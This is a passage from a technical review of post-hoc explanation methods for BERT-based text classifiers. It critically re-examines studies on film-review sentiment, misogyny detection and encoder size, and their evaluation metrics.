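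That comparison is weaker than it looks because it uses the area under the performance curve, and a poorer classifier's curve starts lower. On film reviews, the LSTM starts at an F1 of 0.57 and BERT at 0.86, so the LSTM's area will tend to be smaller even if its explanations are no better. Agreement with people also varies by task. On tweets, the best score is 0.816 for the CNN and 0.774 for BERT, although the paper describes BERT's scores as always higher.

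Comparing methods on the same network avoids the problem of unequal starting points. With BERT on e-SNLI, occlusion agrees with people more than LIME does, at 0.537 against 0.465. In the masking test, where a smaller area is better, occlusion has an area of 55.24, barely better than the 56.05 of random scores, while LIME has 48.14. The two measures therefore rank occlusion and LIME in opposite order, although LIME's area varies a lot between the five trained copies, with a standard deviation of 10.8.

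On film reviews, the L2 version of gradient times input has the best human agreement of all methods with BERT, 0.193 against 0.079 for random scores. Yet masking its top words gives an area of 50.22, no better than the 49.26 for random words. The masking test therefore provides no evidence that BERT depended on the highlighted words more than on others. The paper gives only one random figure per dataset for all three networks, so this comparison with chance is approximate.

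For the LSTM on film reviews, the same method has a human agreement of 0.107 before training and 0.110 after. On e-SNLI, the untrained LSTM already reaches 0.389, compared with 0.297 for random scores and 0.511 after training. An untrained network has learned nothing about the task, so some of the agreement must come from properties of the texts, the word vectors or the network's design. Agreement does depend on training for BERT on e-SNLI, where the untrained copies score 0.254, below random, and the trained ones 0.624.

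## Sentiment and misogyny classifiers built on BERT

The 2020 diagnostic study left out Integrated Gradients, attention and relevance propagation. Three smaller studies of BERT classifiers covered these methods over the next two years, and their recommendations differed. Bodria, Panisson and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability Methods for Natural Language Processing*, ranked Integrated Gradients first. Wu and Ong (2021), in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, found two gradient methods and relevance propagation about equally good, and attention hardly better than chance. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection*, advised against gradients and attention, and recommended SHAP and Sampling-and-Occlusion.

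The three teams also used three different tests, and much of the disagreement comes from there.

### Summed scores on film reviews

Bodria and colleagues used single sentences from film reviews, each positive or negative, with 6,920 for training and 1,821 for testing. They left BERT's own parameters frozen and trained two small parts on top of it, an attention layer and a classifier. With $h_t$ for BERT's final vector for token $t$, and $w_a$ and $W$ for learned vectors, the new parts compute

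$$a_t = \frac{e^{h_t \cdot w_a}}{\sum_i e^{h_i \cdot w_a}}, \qquad f(x) = \sigma\Bigl(W \cdot \sum_t a_t h_t\Bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The weights $a_t$ are not the attention weights inside BERT's 12 layers. They belong to an extra layer, and a standard BERT classifier has no such layer to read them from.

Because the $a_t$ are all positive and add up to 1 for every text, they cannot separate praise from criticism. Bodria and colleagues therefore gave each weight the sign of that token's effect on the classifier:

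$$\hat a_t = a_t \cdot \operatorname{sign}(W \cdot h_t)$$

They compared these scores with LIME and Integrated Gradients in a test they call fidelity. They added up the scores of all tokens in a sentence, counted a positive sum as "positive" and a negative sum as "negative", and checked the result against the classifier's own prediction. They measured fidelity by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random text from the positive group has a higher sum than a random text from the negative group. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

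| Source of scores | AUC against the classifier's predictions | AUC against the true labels | Time for the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.95 | 102 minutes |
| Attention layer | 0.97 | 0.95 | 2 minutes |
| LIME | 0.95 | 0.92 | 1,440 minutes |

Attention therefore comes second and LIME last. Böck, Slijepčević and Zeppelzauer (2024) mistakenly reverse these two in their summary of the study in *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI*. Bodria and colleagues present the choice of method as a trade-off between accuracy and time, since the attention layer was about 50 times faster than Integrated Gradients and 720 times faster than LIME.

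The perfect AUC of Integrated Gradients follows almost entirely from the method's definition. By completeness, its attribution scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. If the baseline output $f(x')$ is the same for every text, this sum is the classifier's output shifted by a constant. Sorting texts by the sum is then the same as sorting them by the output, so every text the classifier labels positive ranks above every text it labels negative. The AUC must therefore be 1.00, apart from errors in approximating the integral.

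Using only the sign of the sum would be a harder test, because the sign changes at the baseline output $f(x')$, while the prediction changes at 0.5. With a baseline output of 0.7, a text with an output of 0.6 is classified as positive although its scores add up to −0.1. Bodria and colleagues describe a rule based on the sign, but an ROC curve normally needs graded values, so they may have used the sums. The classifier itself reached an AUC of 0.98 on the true labels. Sums that ranked the reviews exactly as the classifier does would also have reached 0.98, but the reported AUC was 0.95, so some information was lost.

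A bigger problem is that the test ignores how the scores are distributed across words. If the total of a sentence's Integrated Gradients scores were moved onto the final full stop and every other score set to zero, the explanation would be worthless, but its fidelity would still be perfect because the sum would be unchanged. Exact Shapley values would also pass because of their sum alone.

LIME has no such protection. Its surrogate predicts $w_0 + \sum_i w_i$ for the full text, but the test leaves out $w_0$. If $w_0$ is 0.8 and the word scores add up to −0.2, the surrogate correctly predicts 0.6, yet the sum is negative. LIME can therefore lose points in this test even when its surrogate approximates the classifier well.

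The attention layer could have scored 1.00 too. Before the final $\sigma$, the output is $\sum_t a_t (W \cdot h_t)$, which is already a sum with one term per token. Bodria and colleagues kept only the sign of the second factor and discarded its size. An invented sentence of three words shows the effect:

| Word | $a_t$ | $W \cdot h_t$ | Actual contribution | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
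| First | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.3 | −1.0 | −0.30 | −0.3 |
| Third | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.05 | −0.1 |
| Sum | | | −0.23 | 0.2 |

The classifier predicts "negative", but the attention scores sum to a positive number. Keeping the products would remove this mismatch. However, each $h_t$ already contains information from the other words, so even the products would divide credit among last-layer positions rather than cleanly among words.

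The paper's examples include errors that the overall results don't show, and even a method with an AUC of 1.00 can evidently get the important word wrong. The scores of the three methods correlate strongly on most sentences but negatively on some. In "Not a bad journey at all", Integrated Gradients mishandled "bad", and in "This is pretty dicey material", both LIME and Integrated Gradients missed the negative sense of "dicey".

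### Deleting words on four sentiment datasets

Wu and Ong ran a test in which the ranking of words does matter. They fine-tuned BERT-base separately on four datasets: film review sentences with five grades of sentiment (SST-5), tweets (SemEval), long film reviews (IMDb) and restaurant reviews with five grades (Yelp-5). The SST-5 sentences come from the collection Bodria and colleagues used.

They compared the plain gradient, which they call gradient sensitivity, with gradient times input, relevance propagation and layer-wise attention tracing. Both gradient methods use the L2 norm, which improved the poor results of gradient times input in the 2020 study. Relevance propagation uses the sum of absolute values. None of the scores therefore shows whether a word counts for or against the predicted class.

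Attention tracing starts with a relevance of 1 for the whole text and passes it down through BERT's own attention weights, layer by layer, while ignoring every other part of the network. Suppose that in the last layer the marker token gives 0.7 of its attention to position A and 0.3 to position B. In the layer below, position A took 0.2 from word A and 0.8 from word B, and position B took half from each. The relevance of word A is then

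$$0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.29$$

and word B gets 0.71. The last layer alone would have put A first. Tracing is thus an attempt to undo the mixing that makes raw attention weights hard to interpret.

For the ablation test, Wu and Ong took the texts that each classifier had labelled correctly, deleted words one at a time from the highest score downwards, and recorded accuracy after each deletion. Every curve therefore starts at 100%, which removes the advantage that a weak classifier could gain from a low starting point in the 2020 masking test. On all four datasets, the curves for the two gradient methods and relevance propagation fell in much the same way, while the curve for attention tracing stayed close to the one for deleting random words. Wu and Ong plot these results without giving values, so readers can distinguish attention tracing from the other three methods but cannot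 rank those three.

Some of the similarity among the leading methods comes from how they are defined. Wu and Ong point out that relevance propagation and gradient times input are equivalent in a network that has only linear layers and ReLUs. BERT has attention, normalisation and a different activation function, so the equivalence doesn't hold exactly, but the two methods are still too closely related to count as independent evidence.

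The highest-scored words are consistent with the ablation result. On SST-5, the plain gradient ranks "mess", "disturbing" and "slick" highest, and relevance propagation ranks "repetitive" and "lacks" highest. On tweets, the top five words for attention tracing are "in", "undertaker", "to", "fleetwood" and "excited", and only "excited" carries much sentiment.

Wu and Ong then fine-tuned each classifier a second time from a different random initialisation and correlated the word scores of the two versions. The table also gives each classifier's accuracy:

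| Dataset | Accuracy | Gradient | Gradient times input | Relevance propagation | Attention tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5 | 56.9% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| SemEval | 74.2% | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| IMDb | 89.0% | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Yelp-5 | 66.0% | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The correlations are lower for the two datasets with long texts. They are still high for attention tracing, even though deleting its top words had little more effect than deleting random ones. Both versions are fine-tuned from the same pre-trained BERT, so an explanation that depends mainly on the pre-trained part will look stable.

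The same reservation applies to the test of transfer between similar tasks. Wu and Ong took the words that occur in all four datasets and correlated their scores from one dataset to another. They found strong correlations for all four methods and suggest that what BERT learns carries over between tasks with similar meaning. That may well be true of BERT, but the correlations are poor evidence for the explanations, because attention tracing again passed despite doing badly in the ablation test. A score that depended only on the word, and not on what the classifier did with it, would also transfer well. Zaman and Belinkov's translation test had the same problem, since a method that ignores the prediction came second.

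Wu and Ong's poor result for attention does not contradict the good one that Bodria and colleagues report. Wu and Ong traced the weights inside BERT through 12 layers and judged them by how they ranked words, while Bodria and colleagues used a purpose-built layer next to the output, took the signs from the classifier, and judged the result by a total.

### Word scores for a misogyny classifier

Attanasio and colleagues studied BERT classifiers that label tweets as misogynous or not. The English dataset has 4,000 training tweets and the Italian one has 5,000, with 1,000 test tweets each. The classifiers reached an F1 score, averaged over both classes, of 0.69 in English and 0.80 in Italian. The English classifier wrongly flagged 49% of the harmless test tweets.

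Attanasio (2022), in *Dissecting Deep Language Models*, explains that a misogyny classifier may wrongly flag "Girl, I adore you" because the word "Girl" tends to appear in misogynous texts. An explanation method that exposed this kind of shortcut would help a moderator or developer.

The benchmark compares the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and Sampling-and-Occlusion. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, designed the last of these to measure a word's importance without depending too much on the words around it. To score "very" in "The film is very interesting", the method has a language model propose other words for the neighbouring positions. In each version of the sentence it masks "very" and notes how far the output falls. The score is the average fall:

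$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\bigl[f(\tilde x) - f(\tilde x_{\text{without } i})\bigr]$$

where $\tilde x$ is the text with newly sampled neighbours.

Attanasio and colleagues left out inherently interpretable models, which include prototype networks, because such models "do not find widespread use in NLP-driven practical applications". That is a reasonable limit for a benchmark aimed at people who already have a BERT classifier. But it is a judgement about use in 2022, and it leaves open whether prototypes would have explained the errors better or worse.

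#### "You are a smart woman"

The English classifier labels this sentence misogynous. The second column below shows how erasing each word changes the probability of that label. The columns to its right give the methods' scores, which Attanasio and colleagues rescaled to make them comparable. A positive score means that the word pushes the classifier towards "misogynous".

| Word | Change after erasing | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | Sampling-and-Occlusion |
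|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | −0.001 | 0.11 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| are | 0.011 | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| a | 0.000 | 0.09 | −0.09 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| smart | 0.008 | 0.25 | −0.35 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| woman | −0.476 | 0.27 | −0.20 | 0.78 | 0.52 |

Erasing "woman" lowers the probability by 0.476, while erasing any other word changes it by at most 0.011. SHAP and Sampling-and-Occlusion both single out "woman". The plain gradient also ranks it first, but barely ahead of "smart". Integrated Gradients gives "woman" a negative score, which would make it evidence against the label, and gives its only positive score to "are".

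Sampling-and-Occlusion and SHAP, the two methods that did best on the erasure test, compute their scores by removing words, as the test does, so this example supports the recommendation less strongly than it appears to. The test measures $f(x) - f(x_{\text{without } i})$, which is the quantity inside the brackets of the Sampling-and-Occlusion formula. If Sampling-and-Occlusion left the neighbouring words unchanged, its score would be the erasure result, apart from details such as how a word is masked. SHAP is also close to the test, because an exact Shapley value gives the erasure result a weight of $1/n$, which is one fifth in a sentence of five words. The gradient methods never remove a word.

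#### All seven sentences

The benchmark has no average over the test set. Its case rests on seven sentences with a full set of scores, five of them written by the team. That is few enough to count by hand. In each sentence, one word changes the probability more than any other when erased, and one can check whether the same word has the largest score, ignoring signs:

| Method | Sentences in which it ranks that word first |
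|---|---|
| Gradient | 6 of 7 |
| Sampling-and-Occlusion | 6 of 7 |
| SHAP | 5 of 7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 of 7 |

By this count, the plain gradient does as well as the methods that Attanasio and colleagues recommend, though seven sentences are too few to prove much. Their main criticism of the gradient was that its scores are always positive and so do not show the direction of a word's effect. This is probably because they used the default parameters of Captum, a software library for explaining neural networks, whose gradient function then returns absolute values. Changing that setting would restore the signs but might make the scores less reliable, since averages of signed gradients did badly in the tests by Bastings and colleagues.

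Attanasio and colleagues write that people commonly consider gradients faithful because they directly measure how the output reacts to the input, and they introduce the erasure test for the other methods. Yet they conclude that gradient-based methods do not provide faithful explanations.

Integrated Gradients did perform badly, and its scores also look odd under the sum test used for the film reviews. The classifiers label five of the seven sentences misogynous, but in four of those five, the Integrated Gradients scores for "misogynous" add up to a negative number. One tweet, which is mostly vulgar abuse, has a 0.90 probability of being misogynous, yet all seven of its words have negative scores. If completeness holds, the baseline must have an even higher probability of being misogynous than the tweet. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the output for the baseline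 is near zero, but Attanasio and colleagues report no such check.

The implementation could also be the cause. Attanasio and colleagues mention that they multiply gradients by the word embeddings for Integrated Gradients. With a baseline of zeros, the standard formula already includes this multiplication, so repeating it would break completeness. The −0.20 for "woman" may reflect a poor baseline or a coding error, so rejecting Integrated Gradients for BERT because of it would be rash.

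The recommended methods also sometimes fail by the erasure standard. One harmless tweet contains a vulgar insult that BERT splits into two tokens. Erasing the first token changes the probability by 0.002 and erasing the second changes it by 0.356, yet SHAP gives the first a score of 0.52 and the second only 0.28. In the abusive tweet, Sampling-and-Occlusion gives scores of 0.20 and 0.26 to two vulgar words whose removal barely changes the probability. In this case, Attanasio and colleagues do say that the scores are not faithful.

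A more instructive example is an Italian sentence that opens with a common two-word expletive and then makes a crude remark about a woman. The classifier gives it a 0.03 probability of being misogynous. Erasing the first word of the expletive raises this probability by 0.947, and erasing the second raises it by 0.797. SHAP gives the first word a score of −0.69 and the second −0.01. Attanasio and colleagues call this explanation faithful, although it assigns almost no importance to the second word, whose removal changes the classification.

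This is probably because the second word is a slur on its own, which pushes the prediction towards "misogynous", but forms a harmless curse with the first word, which pushes it the other way. The two effects cancel when averaged over many combinations. The near-zero score may therefore be a correct average but still be useless to someone who wants to know what would change this particular decision.

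#### Whose expectations?

Assessing plausibility requires human judgements of which words should matter. Attanasio and colleagues say in a footnote that they used their own expectations, and they list an evaluation with annotators as future work. Because the four researchers knew the results, they could easily have found a sensible-looking explanation convincing.

Their use of the term "plausibility" causes a further difficulty. No reader would mark "woman" as a reason to call "You are a smart woman" misogynous. They count an explanation that does so as plausible because earlier research had shown that such classifiers are biased against words for women. This expectation is about the classifier's behaviour, so the plausibility test becomes a second, informal test of faithfulness. A method that correctly exposed this bias would get a low score if plausibility were measured in the usual way,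 against human rationales.

The study's best evidence comes from explanations that could be checked in other ways. After the scores pointed to the vulgar insult, Attanasio and colleagues looked at all test tweets containing it and found that the classifier wrongly flagged 93% of the harmless ones, compared with 49% of harmless tweets in the whole test set. They also tried "Ann is in the kitchen", which the classifier labels misogynous with a probability of 0.53. SHAP, Sampling-and-Occlusion and the plain gradient all gave their highest positive score to "Ann", and replacing the name with "David" lowered the probability to 0.14. Unlike erasing a word, this replacement leaves a normal sentence, so damaged input can't explain the drop. These checks confirm that the classifier has a gender bias and that word scores can help find it. They do little to show which method is better, because the plain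 gradient pointed to the same words.

#### Attention maps

Attanasio and colleagues also looked for the bias against "woman" in BERT's attention weights and did not find it. For "You are a smart woman", one head in layer 3 concentrates on "a", but another head in the same layer does not, and by layer 10 the pattern is instead a block around "smart" and "woman". A reader cannot tell from the maps which of these patterns, if any, led to the label. The maps looked the same with effective attention, a corrected version that removes the part of the weights that cannot influence a layer's output.

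Attanasio and colleagues compared the attention maps with Hidden Token Attribution, a method that measures how much each input token contributes to the vectors inside the network. In the lower layers, tokens contribute mainly to their own vectors. In the upper layers, "smart" and "woman" contribute strongly to the vectors of every token in the sentence. Because the attention maps showed different patterns, they concluded that attention weights do not measure a token's contribution, even within a single layer and head, and discouraged using the weights to explain such classifiers.

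The published maps cover four of BERT-base's 144 heads for two sentences, so they are more an illustration than a measurement. But they agree with Wu and Ong's ablation curves, which cover thousands of texts and combine all layers. Together, the maps and curves are fairly good evidence against using BERT's own attention weights to explain a label.

### Later results on hateful text

The verdict against Integrated Gradients has not held up well. In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) deleted the words selected by each of four methods and measured the drop in the classifier's confidence. On English posts, the drop was 0.72 to 0.74 for Integrated Gradients, depending on how the words were selected, and 0.25 to 0.26 for LIME. On posts that mix Hindi and English, it was 0.41 to 0.82 for Integrated Gradients and 0.41 to 0.45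 for LIME. Deleting words ought to suit LIME, which makes the result for Integrated Gradients more impressive. However, the study trained a separate classifier for each method, pulling that method's scores towards human rationales during training, so the figures compare combinations of method and classifier rather than the methods alone.

Yadav, Kaushik and McDaid (2026), in *User‐Based Evaluation of Explainability Techniques for Misogyny Detection in Code‐Mixed Hindi–English*, tested three explanation techniques on users. Integrated Gradients came out as more consistent and plausible, the reverse of what Attanasio and colleagues had concluded from their own reading. This is weak evidence because there were only ten participants, but they were at least from outside the research team.

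In misogyny detection, the quality of an explanation may depend on whether the text is about a woman or a man. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) ran six attribution methods on four BERT-based models and GPT-2, partly with sentence pairs that differ only in gendered words, such as "she" and "he". All six methods could show significant differences between male and female sentences in faithfulness, stability and complexity, even when the training data were balanced. A method that explains "Ann is in the kitchen" well may therefore do worse on the same sentence about David, and testing a handful of sentences would not reveal this. The toolkit ferret, later built with help from some of the researchers behind the misogyny benchmark, computes such measures automatically.

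## Six methods on five encoder models of increasing size

Most of the results so far come from BERT-base, so they don't show whether a method that explains BERT-base well also works for larger encoders. Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita (2025) compared six methods on five encoders in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models* (XAI is short for explainable AI). LIME did best overall, whereas the 2020 diagnostic study had favoured gradients. Mersha et al. also concluded that LIME's explanations get closer to human reasoning as models grow. Both conclusions are weaker than they look from the numbers, because the four measures have serious faults and the five encoders differ in more than size.

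### Encoders, texts and methods

The smallest encoder is TinyBERT, a compact version of BERT with 14.5 million parameters. BERT-base and BERT-large come next, followed by XLM-R large, which is multilingual, and DeBERTa-xlarge, which handles word positions differently from BERT. Mersha and colleagues say DeBERTa-xlarge has 1.5 billion parameters but also call it DeBERTa-large in the same passage, so its exact size is uncertain. They fine-tuned each encoder on 50,000 long film reviews and on 31,016 tweets, using 80% of the texts for training.

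Five of the methods have appeared before: LIME, SHAP, gradient times input, relevance propagation and attention weights. The sixth, Grad-CAM, comes from image recognition. It takes the activations in one layer, weights each by how strongly the output for a class responds to it, and adds up the weighted activations at each position. For relevance propagation, the study used a general-purpose rule rather than one adapted to Transformers.

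The paper does not specify how it combined each token's gradient values into one score, or which layers and heads supplied the attention weights. The first omission matters because Atanasova and colleagues got very different results for gradient times input depending on whether they used the mean or the L2 norm. A low score for gradient times input may therefore reflect the aggregation rule.

### The results on film reviews

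Each cell below gives the result for TinyBERT first and for DeBERTa-xlarge second.

| Method | Human agreement (high is good) | Robustness (low is good) | Consistency (high is good) | Contrastivity (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.877 → 0.969 | 0.006 → 0.009 | 0.967 → 0.990 | 0.707 → 0.577 |
| SHAP | 0.414 → 0.663 | 0.036 → 0.214 | 0.900 → 0.978 | 0.645 → 0.545 |
| Gradient times input | 0.078 → 0.313 | 0.111 → 0.301 | 0.934 → 0.980 | 0.749 → 0.394 |
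| Grad-CAM | 0.144 → 0.650 | 0.024 → 0.037 | −0.959 → −0.975 | 0.569 → 0.364 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.643 → 0.198 | 0.321 → 0.912 | 0.942 → 0.989 | 0.772 → 0.937 |
| Attention | 0.166 → 0.065 | 0.002 → 0.007 | 0.9999 → 0.9999 | 0.155 → 0.038 |

LIME leads on human agreement, attention on robustness and consistency, and relevance propagation on contrastivity. The pattern is much the same on the tweets, except that LIME's human agreement on BERT-base is 0.469, below SHAP at 0.573 and relevance propagation at 0.599.

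The companion paper *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI* (Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues, 2025) reports identical figures for LIME, SHAP, relevance propagation and attention, so these results come from the same experiments and are not a replication. It replaces the other two gradient methods with Integrated Gradients, whose agreement with humans on reviews rises from 0.070 for TinyBERT to 0.372 for DeBERTa-xlarge, still far below LIME's.

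### Human agreement by exact rank

Three machine learning experts annotated 100 texts from each dataset by ranking the most important words. For a text with $n$ ranked words, the measure is

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} P(k)\,\mathrm{rel}(k)$$

and the study averages it over all texts. This looks like the average precision of the 2020 study, but $\mathrm{rel}(k)$ is 1 only if the explanation and the annotators put the same word at rank $k$. $P(k)$ is the share of such matches among the first $k$ ranks.

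Mersha and colleagues illustrate the rule with a sentence about a "fantastic, fascinating, and delightful" film. The annotators rank the words as fantastic, fascinating, absolutely, delightful, movie. The explanation has the same order, but with the last two words swapped. The first three ranks match and contribute 1 each, so the score is 3/5 = 0.6. Ordinary average precision would be 1, because the explanation contains the same five words.

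The rule can be much harsher than that. If the explanation had moved "movie" from last place to first and kept the other words in the annotators' order, no rank would match and the score would be 0.

LIME's 0.969 on DeBERTa-xlarge is remarkably high by this standard. If the annotators ranked five words per review, as in the example, the smallest possible error, a different word in fifth place, lowers a review's score by 0.2. To average 0.969, LIME must then reproduce all five ranks exactly in at least 85 of the 100 reviews. The annotators of the ERASER film reviews did not agree that closely even on which words matter.

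The paper does not report how far the three experts agreed with each other, how it merged their rankings, or whether they had seen any explanations beforehand. The experiments may have used a more lenient rule than the published one. Until someone repeats the annotation, the figure of 0.969 is poor evidence of how closely LIME matches human judgment.

### Robustness and the size of the scores

The robustness measure compares the explanation of a text $x$ with that of a slightly changed version $x'$:

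$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl\lvert \phi_k(x) - r_k\,\phi_k(x')\bigr\rvert$$

Here $N$ is the number of texts, $K$ the number of words in an explanation and $\phi_k$ the score of word $k$. The factor $r_k$ is 1 if word $k$ still occurs in the changed text and 0 otherwise.

These are raw differences, and Mersha and colleagues don't describe putting the six methods' scores on a common scale. Dividing all of a method's scores by 100 would make it appear 100 times as robust without changing how it ranks words. Atanasova and colleagues rescaled the differences in their consistency tests because some methods produce very small scores.

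Attention shows how much this can matter. The weights that one token assigns to a text add up to 1. In a review of 300 tokens, the average weight is therefore 0.0033, and two sets of weights with nothing in common would still differ by only

$$\frac{2}{300} \approx 0.0067$$

per token. Attention's results on reviews range from 0.002 to 0.007. If the study used weights of this kind, such values could come from stable explanations or from quite unstable ones. The conclusion that attention suits applications where stability is paramount does not follow.

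According to the paper, the factor restricts the comparison to words present in both versions. But if the change deletes word $k$, then $r_k = 0$ and the formula counts the word's whole original score as instability. The paper lists masking, synonym replacement and deletion as possible changes but doesn't indicate which ones produced the results.

### Contrastivity needs more than its formula

Contrastivity asks whether a method highlights different words for different classes. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

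$$\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_i P(i)\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

where $P(i)$ and $Q(i)$ are the importance of word $i$ for two classes. The formula requires two lists of positive numbers that each add up to 1. LIME, SHAP and gradient times input can all give negative scores, and the paper does not explain how it converted them.

The result can depend on how the scores are normalized. Suppose LIME gives two words scores of 0.4 and −0.2 for "positive". With only two classes, the scores for "negative" are −0.4 and 0.2. Dividing the absolute values by their sum gives both classes the same distribution, two thirds and one third, so the divergence is 0. Softmax gives a divergence of 0.17. If all the scores were ten times as large, softmax would give 5.97, although the ranking of the words would not change.

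Large scores would thus worsen a method's robustness and, with softmax, improve its contrastivity. Relevance propagation fits this account, with the worst robustness and the best contrastivity on DeBERTa-xlarge. SHAP does not, because its robustness also worsens with larger encoders but its contrastivity falls. The 0.937 for relevance propagation may reflect a real difference between classes, but the published description is too incomplete to tell.

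Attention inevitably scores low because ordinary attention weights do not depend on the class. This means $P = Q$, so the divergence should be exactly 0. The study reports values from 0.038 to 0.155 on reviews, so its calculation must have differed in some way from comparing two classes on the same text.

### Consistency with attention weights

The consistency test follows the rationale consistency of the 2020 study but replaces hidden activations with attention weights. For two copies of an encoder and a text $x_i$, $D_A$ is the distance between the copies' attention weights, averaged over all layers, and $D_E$ is the distance between their explanations. The measure is the rank correlation over all texts:

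$$\rho = \operatorname{Spearman}\bigl(\{D_A(x_i)\},\ \{D_E(x_i)\}\bigr)$$

When the explanation consists of attention weights, both distances compare almost the same numbers. The correlation of 0.9999 on every encoder and both datasets is therefore expected, and it doesn't show whether attention explains predictions. The test is also questionable for the other methods, since they score higher when they vary along with attention, which did poorly in Wu and Ong's ablation test.

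With hidden activations, the 2020 study's correlations for BERT on film reviews ranged from −0.08 to 0.43 across methods. Mersha and colleagues report at least 0.937 on BERT-base for every method except Grad-CAM. Text length may contribute to such high values, because both distances can depend on the number of tokens. Mersha and colleagues did not include a comparison with random scores, which would have helped to settle this.

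Grad-CAM's correlations, around −0.96 on reviews, look like a sign error. The paper takes them as evidence of instability, but an unstable method would produce values near 0. A correlation of −0.96 means that the explanations consistently differ most where attention differs least. The paper names cosine similarity and Euclidean distance as possible distance measures. Cosine similarity rises as two vectors become more alike, while Euclidean distance falls, so using one for attention and the other for explanations would reverse the sign.

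### The combined score

The overall ranking gives each measure a weight of one quarter and subtracts robustness from 1, so that high values are good throughout:

$$\mathrm{CWS} = \tfrac{1}{4}\bigl(\text{agreement} + \text{consistency} + \text{contrastivity} + 1 - \text{robustness}\bigr)$$

Only 10 of the 30 published scores for film reviews follow from this formula and the study's own results. For DeBERTa-xlarge, the differences are:

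| Method | Published score | Score from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.861 | 0.881 |
| SHAP | 0.743 | 0.743 |
| Gradient times input | 0.706 | 0.597 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.697 | 0.251 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.681 | 0.553 |
| Attention | 0.544 | 0.524 |

LIME ranks first either way, but the gaps between the other methods change a lot. The published LIME score is identical to the one for tweets, so it is probably a copying error.

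Grad-CAM's published score for TinyBERT, 0.662, supports the suspicion that its consistency value has the wrong sign. The formula gives 0.662 only with a consistency of +0.959, while the published −0.959 gives 0.182. If the sign is also wrong for DeBERTa-xlarge, Grad-CAM's score there would be 0.738, almost level with SHAP's.

### Does LIME improve with model size?

The claim that LIME benefits from larger models rests on human agreement:

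| Encoder | LIME on reviews | LIME on tweets |
|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 0.877 | 0.757 |
| BERT-base | 0.698 | 0.469 |
| BERT-large | 0.890 | 0.802 |
| XLM-R large | 0.945 | 0.887 |
| DeBERTa-xlarge | 0.969 | 0.912 |

Agreement falls sharply from TinyBERT to BERT-base, and on reviews it is barely higher for BERT-large than for TinyBERT. XLM-R and DeBERTa have the highest agreement, but they differ from BERT in design and training data as well as size. The effects of these three factors cannot be separated using only five encoders from different families.

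Classifier accuracy, which the study does not report, is another possible cause. When a classifier mistakes a positive review for a negative one, an explanation of its prediction should highlight words that seem to support "negative", while annotators who know the true label mark the words of praise. A more accurate classifier makes fewer such mistakes, so agreement with the annotators can rise even if LIME is no better at explaining individual predictions.

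Mersha and colleagues attribute LIME's success to its focus on single predictions, and say that gradient methods depend on the behaviour of the entire model. This contrast is doubtful, because a gradient is also computed for a single input and is at least as local as LIME's regression.

More importantly, none of the four measures is an ablation test, which would check whether removing LIME's top words changes the prediction more than removing other words. Agreement with human rationales is no substitute for such a test, as Basu and Chakraborty (2026) found in *ICE* for the generative language models GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral. For about 400 e-SNLI texts per model, they measured how much each explanation overlapped with the human rationale and how often its top 20% of tokens preserved the prediction better than random selections of the same size. The correlation between the two was below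 0.04 in absolute value for all three models. The samples were too small to rule out a weak correlation but large enough to detect a strong one.

Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of size more cleanly and got different results. In *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, they compared four versions of a single model, DeBERTaV3, with 22 to 304 million parameters. They explained 100 texts per dataset and measured both overlap with human rationales and comprehensiveness, the drop in probability after deleting the top words. The datasets included e-SNLI and CoS-e, a set of commonsense questions with five possible answers each.

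| Version | e-SNLI: overlap | e-SNLI: comprehensiveness | CoS-e: overlap | CoS-e: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.282 | 0.726 | 0.233 | 0.304 |
| Small | 0.259 | 0.724 | 0.231 | 0.316 |
| Base | 0.254 | 0.764 | 0.235 | 0.356 |
| Large | 0.256 | 0.778 | 0.230 | 0.391 |

Larger models classified more accurately, but LIME's explanations did not overlap more with human annotations. Comprehensiveness increased, most clearly on CoS-e, where the gain of 0.087 is about three times its standard error. This gain may not mean that LIME became more faithful, because a probability that starts higher has more room to fall. Heyen and colleagues suspect that LIME reflects the computations of larger models less well, since accuracy improves and human agreement does not. That inference is also uncertain, because a larger model may become more accurate by using cues that people would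 not mark.

Their largest model is small compared with DeBERTa-xlarge, so they cannot rule out an effect in larger models. Zhou, Adel and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Pre-Trained Language Models with Attribution Scores*, covered a wider range of sizes but did not test LIME. They compared RoBERTa-large, an encoder with 355 million parameters, with Vicuna, a generative model with 13 billion, on 100 tweets. With Shapley sampling, average precision against human rationales was 0.56 for RoBERTa and 0.59 for Vicuna. With Integrated Gradients, it was 0.57 for both. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, reviewed both studies and found no clear sign that larger models receive more plausible explanations.

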